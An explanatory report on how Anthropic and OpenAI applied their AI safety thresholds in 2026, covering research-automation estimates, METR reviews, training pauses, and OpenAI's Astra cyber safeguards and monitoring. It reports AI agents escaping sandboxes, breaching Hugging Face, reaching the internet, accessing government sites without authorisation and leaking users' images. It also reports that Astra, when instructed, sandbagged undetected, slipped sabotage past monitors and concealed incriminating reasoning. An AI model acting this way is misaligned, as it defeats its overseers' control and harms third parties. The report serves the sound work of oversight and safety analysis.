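The nearest equivalent to the customer classifiers is surveillance of the company's own AI development. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system that would keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles. OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token, or fragment of text, that its most capable models produce during certain training, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin puts the extra computation at about 20%, close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's lighter biological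 classifiers needed in 2025. On 18 November, OpenAI published separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include training without an internet connection and a way to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

Outsiders can probe a public classifier, as the paid jailbreakers and the UK AI Security Institute did in 2025, but they can probe a company's internal monitoring only if the company gives them access.

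### A speed-up that outsiders cannot measure

The biological tests had many weaknesses, but outsiders could repeat most of them. SecureBio ran its own questions on OpenAI's models, and Hong and colleagues ran their own laboratory trial. Outsiders could also compare people who had a model with people who did not.

Research automation has no control group like those in biological uplift trials. To know how much AI has sped up its progress, a company needs to know how fast it would have advanced in the same year without AI. It has to estimate that from earlier trends, then decide how much of any acceleration came from automation and how much from extra chips, new staff or a lucky discovery. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires only that automation be a "plausible" cause of a doubling in the pace of progress, a sensibly low bar because nobody can prove the cause. Anthropic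 must still determine whether the doubling has happened or is coming.

The data for this are also private: scores for unreleased models, records of training runs, and employees' accounts of how they work. METR could examine Anthropic's claims only because the company gave it 11 weeks of access. Even then, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

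OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, suggested basing shared industry thresholds on perplexity and other tests, People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A common measure would be an improvement, but perplexity has serious problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

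The thresholds also differ in timing. In 2025, the companies tested specific models before launch, so each decision had a natural date. Anthropic's present threshold describes the pace of a whole research programme, which can cross the line between launches. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the pace of progress had doubled, a six-month gap would contain a year's worth of progress at the old speed. A sustained acceleration also takes time to confirm, and OpenAI's late sign by definition appears only after several months of it. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

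### Two estimates on either side of the line

A small difference in measurement can determine whether a company has crossed a threshold set at twice the normal speed of AI progress. Suppose two competent teams study the same company in the same month. One estimates that progress is 1.9 times its normal speed, and the other estimates 2.1. Each estimate has a margin of error of 0.4 either way, so both ranges include 2.

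The ranges overlap almost entirely, and both include 2. If these are ordinary 95% margins, two teams measuring the same true speed would differ by 0.2 or more about half the time by chance alone. The first team's data imply about a 31% chance that the true figure is 2 or higher, and the second team's about 69%, so neither result settles whether it is. With the uncertainty METR reported for Anthropic, a range of 1.3 to 3 around a best guess of 2, the chances would be about 40% for the first team and 59% for the second.

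In Anthropic's example of 9-fold annual growth, effective compute would grow about 65-fold in a year under the first estimate and about 101-fold under the second. The threshold is 81-fold. The two estimates overlap, even though these figures look far apart.

The company has crossed the threshold, and the promises about "highly capable" models apply, if it uses the second team's figure but not if it uses the first team's, even though its models, security and staff are the same in both cases. The company also chooses which benchmarks to include and which earlier period to treat as normal, and either choice could easily change the result by 0.2.

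Under the version 2.2 rule that decided the Opus 4 case, both teams' figures would have led to the same result, because neither could show that the company was well below 2.

Version 3.4 no longer has the requirement that led to the precautionary activation in May 2025. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it "determines" that one of the two tests is satisfied. It can still be cautious, since a rising estimate of 1.9 would justify a declaration under the "expect" wording.

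### Protection against states, insiders and the model itself

The ASL-3 Security Standard did not cover employees with access to the model weights or states that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic's industry recommendations for the automated R&D threshold cover both. Anthropic recommends security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, high enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. It also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including restrictions on everyone up to the chief executive. Otherwise, a few people at a company whose models can do its research could gain enormous power with little need for anyone else's cooperation.

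Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard. It plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, the first of which it had launched by April 2026, and to set up the logging system, test its models' behaviour regularly and improve its internal jailbreak testing. The gap between these plans and the recommendations is much larger than at the biological threshold for known weapons, where Anthropic expects to continuously meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

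The third requirement is that developers make a strong argument that their models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. This has no biological counterpart. Anthropic could judge the classifiers for Opus 4 without knowing the model's goals, by running 10,000 jailbreak prompts and counting how many the classifiers stopped. Good behaviour in a test of a model's goals is weaker evidence, because a capable model may recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere.

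Anthropic warns in its recommendations that by the time AI can do most AI research, it may also be doing much of the research on whether AI is safe. A company would then rely on its models for part of the evidence about those same models, and Anthropic recommends treating such evidence as possibly manipulated. In biology, human experts at Deloitte and SecureBio could examine the results, and the model's only part in grading itself was some automated scoring.

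### An ability the company wants

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sells help with making biological weapons. Blocking such help costs money and annoys some biologists, and Anthropic had to loosen the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 when they blocked too much legitimate work. But even an imprecise biological safeguard leaves the rest of the product intact. If Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic therefore lost very little in 2025 by treating it as dangerous.

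The ability to build better models faster triggers a research-automation threshold, and it is also what an AI company most wants. An effective restriction would take away some of that advantage. If the alarm were false, the company would lose months of progress for nothing, and competitors might overtake it in that time. People Matters reports that OpenAI said its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models hurt it competitively. OpenAI argues for common standards so that cautious developers do not lose out.

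The same incentive gives a company a reason to keep its estimate below 2, though it also has some reason to give a higher one, since it might want investors to know how much its AI speeds up its research. Version 3.0 also made it easier to admit crossing the threshold. Under version 2.2, reaching AI R&D-5 would have required a level of security that Anthropic has since suggested it might be unable to achieve alone. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can declare that it has crossed the threshold, as it did in November 2026, without automatically having to stop training, internal use or release.

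## What happened when Anthropic reached its research-automation threshold?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required an affirmative case about sabotage at the lower of its two research-automation thresholds. Anthropic began preparing in the summer of 2025, soon after it released Claude Opus 4, by writing a trial case before it needed one. The trial covered Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1.

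Sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative, such as tampering with its successor's training or with the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic concluded that the risk from both models was "very low but not negligible", and argued that this would also hold for later models within limits it set out. Anthropic's own staff and METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-5, reviewed the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic has since kept this arrangement, in which METR reads the full text and the public gets a shorter version along with METR's opinion of it.

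### From sabotage to speed

In February 2026, Anthropic published its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 but still did not concede that the model had reached the lower threshold. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. Between those dates, Anthropic replaced the RSP and removed the lower threshold, so it never had to say when a model reached it.

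The new policy required Anthropic to judge how fast AI was progressing and how much of that speed came from AI itself. Anthropic first attempted this in the section on automated research in its February Risk Report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed that section and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how people used the models. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it automated all of it. That objection is central to the threshold because a company could double its speed while still employing all its researchers.

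### August 2026: "by less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering its models and activities up to 15 July. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic sabotage from very low to low. It also disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release.

Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, found Anthropic noticeably less confident in the rating than before and noted that the best task-based tests had saturated. A test can't measure further improvement once a model gets nearly everything right, so Anthropic had lost some of its most direct evidence about what a single model could do.

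Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that AI had significantly increased the overall pace of its research, but not yet to twice what it would have been without AI. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the estimated speedup as "by less than a factor of 2".

Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, though it believed its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going until July. To cross the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. If the progress of 2025 meets that description, the threshold is higher. For example, if progress in 2025 ran at 1.4 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have to reach 2.8 times the earlier pace.

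Anthropic added that comparison on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the Risk Report, and said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Its reason was sound, but the change also made it easier for Anthropic to stay below the threshold in August.

An outside calculation had produced a higher number, though for a different quantity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he considered.

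In a simplified version of such a model, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Extra code helps research only to the extent that research consists of coding. If coding accounts for a third of the value of the work, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of eight is two. If half the new code is padding, output rises to only about 1.6 times its original level. Kwa acknowledged that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

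Even if Kwa is right, his result is compatible with Anthropic's, because he estimated researchers' productivity, not the pace of AI progress.

### What METR found in the unredacted report

METR published its review of the August section on 5 November. It had read the unredacted report and, by Zinner's account, thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. It thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but said that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

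A factor of 1.97 is less than 2. In Anthropic's example of 9-fold annual growth, it would mean about 76-fold growth against a threshold of 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell the two apart, and METR's published range for Anthropic extends well above and below the threshold.

The public wording was therefore accurate but left out the most important fact, which was how close the factor was to the threshold. A reader told only that it was below 2 might have assumed it was 1.3 or 1.5. Anthropic knew, or could have worked out from its own figures, that there was almost no room left. This is the best-supported complaint about Anthropic's candour in the episode, and the public learned of the omission only because METR had seen the private text.

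METR's review appeared 83 days after the Risk Report and 113 days after the date the report covered. If progress was running at double speed, those 113 days contained more than seven months of progress at the ordinary rate. A review published that late can correct the record, but it can't influence a decision about the model it examines.

METR published a broader assessment of Anthropic's acceleration on the same day, based on its 11 weeks of access. The assessment depended on what Anthropic recorded and chose to share, and Anthropic had a say in what METR could publish. According to Zinner, METR could not pass on material including "forecasts of metrics for future models". Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

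That is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of what accelerates AI research would help anyone trying to accelerate it. But it also means that evidence is harder to publish the more relevant it is to the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared, based on its forecasts, that it had crossed the threshold.

### A declaration in a share prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company doing so in the United States must describe the main risks of its business to investors. It filed its prospectus in October and amended it twice within about two weeks. Zinner compared the three versions:

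- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it in the past. The amended prospectus also said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the research-automation threshold.
- On 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had determined that it had met the threshold. It dropped a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

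The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November, one day before the declaration. In it, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers.

Anthropic assessed one model in the card and the direction of its whole research programme in the filing, so the two documents do not contradict each other. It wrote in the filing that its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. The RSP allows this because Anthropic can count either an expected or an observed doubling.

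Anthropic noted in the prospectus that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. If it had waited for a clear trend in those indicators, it would have made its declaration months after the acceleration began.

On its face, this was a cautious decision. Anthropic made the less convenient finding when it could have cited its uncertain assessment of Mythos 5.2 and the researchers who thought the line was still uncrossed in July, and waited for its next Risk Report.

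There are two reasons to give Anthropic less credit for the declaration. First, its lawyers had their own reasons to want the statement in the filing, because a company that plays down a known risk in a prospectus can face lawsuits from investors, while one that overstates a risk rarely does. Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Second, the declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

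Outsiders also cannot check it. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. The forecasts that might show this are among the material METR could not publish. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and promised further reports. In the Mythos 5.2 card, it had similarly promised to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration.

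Anthropic told investors that, as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where no person or group could easily understand and control them.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

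### What Anthropic held back on 30 November

Eleven days after the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei announced restrictions that affected training, internal use and release to different degrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic had already done on its own.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data. It had planned to start in November and will now start in January 2027 at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour follows its developers' intentions. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic plans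 to delay further if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic limited internal use much less. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. They may use it for security and safety research once they have confirmed it is safe to use internally. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment.

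It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the pause will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more of its research into similar environments.

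Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused the training delay. Ortutay quotes him as wanting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it was working out what meeting the threshold implied. The timing suggests that the measures were part of the answer.

### How much the measures slow Anthropic down

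Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right about the effect on competition, because a company that is two months ahead loses most of its lead if it waits six weeks.

The effect on the pace of AI progress is smaller. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks of the year, progress at twice the normal speed would have averaged about 1.8 times normal over the whole year. It stopped much less than that. Its researchers could still look for better methods in small experiments, and they can use any they find when pretraining begins.

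The 14-day wait barely slows research, because staff can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If a new model made research 10% faster than its predecessor did, two weeks without it would lose about a day and a half of progress. The wait is more useful for giving people time to study the new model before it helps build the next one, which Amodei gives as one of its purposes. He regards it as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI with no human involvement. He wants legislation to set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a regulator extend it. Under the same assumption, that would delay progress by six to nine days per model and give researchers four to six times as long to find problems.

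The measures still burden Anthropic, especially the hold on general release, which delays income from its newest models. In 2025, by contrast, it reported no delay to the training or release of Opus 4.

### What the policy required

Almost everything Anthropic announced on 30 November was voluntary. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly alone in the lead, or if every competitor at the threshold can show that it has contained the risk.

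Neither situation seems to have existed in November, since it would be hard to argue that Anthropic was clearly alone in the lead or that all its rivals had proved their models safe. Amodei himself wrote that the leading companies are close together. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Freedom Bunker quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

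| Measure | Status under RSP 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining | Voluntary, since neither condition for a compulsory delay appears to apply |
| 14-day wait | Voluntary; the policy has no waiting period |
| Hold on general release | Voluntary, for the same reason as the training delay |
| Staff transfers | Voluntary, though they help with work the policy lists |
| Restricted clusters | Not specified, but relevant to the security research the policy lists |
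| Evaluators working inside the company | Voluntary, and separate from the outside review of Risk Reports |

Anthropic had said in its policy that it would consider pausing in other situations too. It later held back in one, which is evidence that it meant what it said. But the delay is voluntary, so Anthropic decides when to end it, and in January it will judge for itself whether its safeguards have improved enough.

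At this threshold, the policy commits Anthropic to a programme of work, and the November measures cover only part of it. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security. The restricted clusters are a step in that direction, and so is the work on its internal systems, where Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain. Amodei presented the figure as typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry.

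In another security project, Anthropic is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, and Claude is speeding up the work. This closes off attacks through a supplier's code, but it also means that Claude writes more of the systems that protect Claude, while Anthropic lists sabotage by its own models as a risk to plan for. The change may well be worthwhile, since attacks through suppliers are common and AI sabotage is still mostly hypothetical, but it makes checking the code more important.

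The planned "eyes on everything" logging system is probably the most important protection against that kind of sabotage. The measures reported on 30 November don't show that it is finished, and the 11 months of missing contractor logs are somewhat concerning.

Anthropic also aims to make its own staff better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This goal is demanding, but unlike most of the others, it could be checked with a simple count. Reaching it would also matter for the release hold, since Anthropic is waiting until it can detect misuse better. The remaining goal is to regularly test Claude's behaviour and tendencies, using interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and deliberate attempts to fool the tests.

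Anthropic has to publish its progress on all of this in its next Risk Report, due between 14 November 2026 and 14 February 2027. It could therefore keep to its policy and still begin pretraining in January, before the public has seen the report. Under the legislation Amodei proposes, a company would have to assess the risks before it started training a new frontier model.

### A threshold met without a model that meets it

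The declaration of 10 November created a problem that Anthropic may not have foreseen when it wrote the policy. Several of the policy's obligations depend on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has itself crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic had met the threshold as a company, but it did not consider any of its released models to have crossed it.

On a literal reading, the effects are uneven:

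- The promises to delay cover a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a declaration based on expectations can bring them into play, subject to the conditions about competitors.
- The compulsory outside review of Risk Reports also depends on a highly capable model. If no existing model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic could argue that this rule does not yet apply.
- The 30-day deadline for publishing a risk analysis concerns models already in internal use, so a forecast about future models does not start that clock.

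Anthropic may interpret its policy more generously. In the policy's summary table, it simply promises Risk Reports subject to outside review at this threshold, although according to a footnote the table adds nothing to the detailed rules. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time. If Anthropic holds one, the rules are fairly strict. The reviewer must get a version of the report with nothing removed except what the law requires, and Anthropic will ask for a public commentary within 30 days. METR's review, which appeared in November, took much longer. The people involved may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, which needs more careful checking now that anyone can buy its shares.

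The gap matters because Anthropic relied on forecasts when it declared that it had reached the threshold, and an outside reviewer would need to see those forecasts. The natural remedy would be for Anthropic to start the review whenever it makes such a declaration, whichever model it concerns.

### The response

Some critics thought Anthropic had gone too far, or was asking others to. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay "Skynet with a press office". According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thought that rules aimed at companies with large legal departments would let established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. These objections to the proposed laws do not apply to a company that delays its own model.

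The more direct objection to the delay is that rivals will use the time. Google's releases in October and November partly support it, and Anthropic had made the same argument when it rewrote the RSP in February. Amodei answers that a company can influence others by example. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He offers no data, and the effect would be hard to separate from the effects of public pressure and the companies' own accidents.

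Others thought the measures fell far short. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and pointed to a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In the essay, Amodei had rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

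Zvi Mowshowitz criticised that last claim in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He found no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or expects that it would notice if it could not. He wanted a much better safety case. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part, because universal participation would remove the objection based on China and leave only the other two.

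This is a fair challenge, since a promise to stop helps only if the company can recognise when it should. The threshold makes the challenge more pressing, because past it a company's models may be producing much of the evidence about their own safety.

In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and Amodei reports that this work has begun. Mowshowitz praised the promise, which OpenAI had matched, but was disappointed that neither company was giving evaluators everything an employee would see. He wrote that this was because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Similar confidentiality concerns had kept Anthropic's forecasts out of METR's assessment a few weeks earlier.

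Mowshowitz also worried about making risk reports a legal requirement. Anthropic had already written one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its RSP alongside it. He took this as a sign that a company will give a regulator one document and use another for its real decisions.

Amodei's own proposal goes further than Anthropic's policy. It would let regulators block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic gave up a similar rule of its own in February because it did not bind competitors. The two positions are consistent because a law would bind competitors too. Until there is such a law, Anthropic can start training its next model whenever it decides that it is ready.

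## What has OpenAI done at its Critical cyber threshold and on research automation?

In 2025, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, its Astra model appeared to have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had to decide what the promise meant in practice.

The cyber case is the closest intermediate test between biology and research automation. At the High level in biology, OpenAI needed misuse safeguards only for release, but at the Critical level in cyber it needed safeguards during development too. It also had to guard against the model acting on its own inside the company, which is the main worry at research-automation thresholds.

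### The finding of 7 August

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

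As with ChatGPT agent, this was a precautionary activation that the framework allowed but did not require. OpenAI made a similar comparison, pointing to its June 2025 preparations for biology and writing that it was applying the same principle. But in 2025 it announced each biological decision on launch day, while this time it published its finding within a day, almost four weeks before release.

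OpenAI also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. The controls included isolated test environments, limits on network access, encryption of the model weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

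OpenAI published the evidence a month later in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The score is less convincing than it looks because OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from memory and used that.

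OpenAI's best evidence came from long exercises against real software. Staff gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but could not offer it ideas. Astra broke out of a browser after 29 hours, although experts later found that the build it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. In a separate exercise, it took 12 hours or less to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

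The security company Irregular also tested Astra, which solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described successful attacks on two, so it could have argued that Astra fell short. Instead it chose the stricter category, as it had with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, though this time the choice had real drawbacks.

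### What stopped, and what caused it

OpenAI had stopped some work before it reached any conclusion about Astra. On 20 July, it discovered that its agents had compromised its own research systems during the Hugging Face breach. It shut down the service in which models run code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It announced this pause on 18 August, after the two weeks were over.

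OpenAI has explained the cause in different ways. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the breach had shown how urgent they were. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that after the breach it had paused the training to harden its systems. The dates fit the later account better, since the heaviest restrictions on training began on 20 July, more than two weeks before the finding about Astra.

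That finding led to further restrictions. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still paused. It was moving safety research to the new environments first. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

| Start | What stopped | Cause | How it ended |
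|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Training: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and much work in which models run code | Incident (Hugging Face) | Work resumed case by case under new controls |
| 7 August | Training and internal use of Astra wherever controls fell short | Threshold (possible Critical cyber) | Each workload resumed once it met the controls |
| By 18 August | Training: the largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Both | Restarted 28 August |
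| 7 August | Release of Astra | Threshold | Limited release from 3 September |
| Late September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Incident (an agent reached the internet) | Training resumed, without internet access, by mid-November |
| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor behaviour in tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November |

These were the first reported occasions on which OpenAI stopped training for safety reasons. But pausing one model can leave the rest of a company's research largely unaffected. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter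 of this computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI sensibly concluded that computing power freed by new controls will go to other research. This hardly matters if the danger is one model's hacking ability, because that model is still on hold. But a pause of this kind does little to reduce the danger if the problem is that research as a whole is moving too fast.

OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, although a plain reading of its framework suggests a complete halt. Fortune described the policy as committing OpenAI to pause development at this threshold while it worked out further protections. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical only on 1 September, in the same post in which it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. By then the largest run had been going for four days.

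OpenAI never had a model that was officially both Critical and unprotected. Between 7 August and 1 September it did more than its policy strictly required, because its promise to halt applied only to models that had reached the Critical level, and this one only might have. But this sequence also means that nobody has seen OpenAI halt because of the promise when it would have preferred to continue.

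### The safeguards for Astra

OpenAI had not specified its Critical safeguards in advance, so it had to design them while Astra was already in use inside the company. The two dangers it identified were that people would use Astra to attack well-protected systems and that Astra would do so without anyone asking.

OpenAI mostly strengthened the methods against misuse that it had used in 2025. In its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers screened what the model did not refuse, and OpenAI applied stricter refusals to accounts that looked risky. It also restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

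The second danger had no equivalent in the 2025 biological safeguards. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, but not all training and testing in which models used tools. It was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what that model could do.

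OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI replayed the records of the July breach through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, Business Today reports. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system with that breach in mind.

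OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attempt something similar. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that its agents had been working on in July and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

That is a large improvement, but two findings in the system card weaken it. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the internal monitors. OpenAI had not seen Astra do this unprompted to any comparable degree, and overall judged it better behaved than its predecessor. On 9 September, OpenAI added to the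 card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI followed the same procedure in 2025, and the public again saw only a summary of the report behind the decision. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, with ChatGPT subscribers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

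Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the August pause to contrast itself with OpenAI, saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some releases but that "neither is stopping".

### A second escape and a cancelled release

In its August announcement, OpenAI described network controls designed so that one compromised service could not, by itself, give a model access to the internet. In September, a model in training reached the internet anyway by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

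The new monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. But the containment had failed, and the quick response did not prevent all harm. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task and that the episode led to a leak of users' images. It also reports that OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites.

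OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, a broader pause than the one in August. The Press Trust of India dated the escape to 20 September and reported the pause later that month. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards adequate. It paused because of an incident, not a capability threshold. The incident showed that some of its protections in training were not good enough.

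It is unclear how long the pause lasted. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls it brief, but reports that by 17 November OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting the models off from the internet. The pause may therefore have lasted more than a month. At the end of November, TechCrunch was still asking OpenAI whether it was over.

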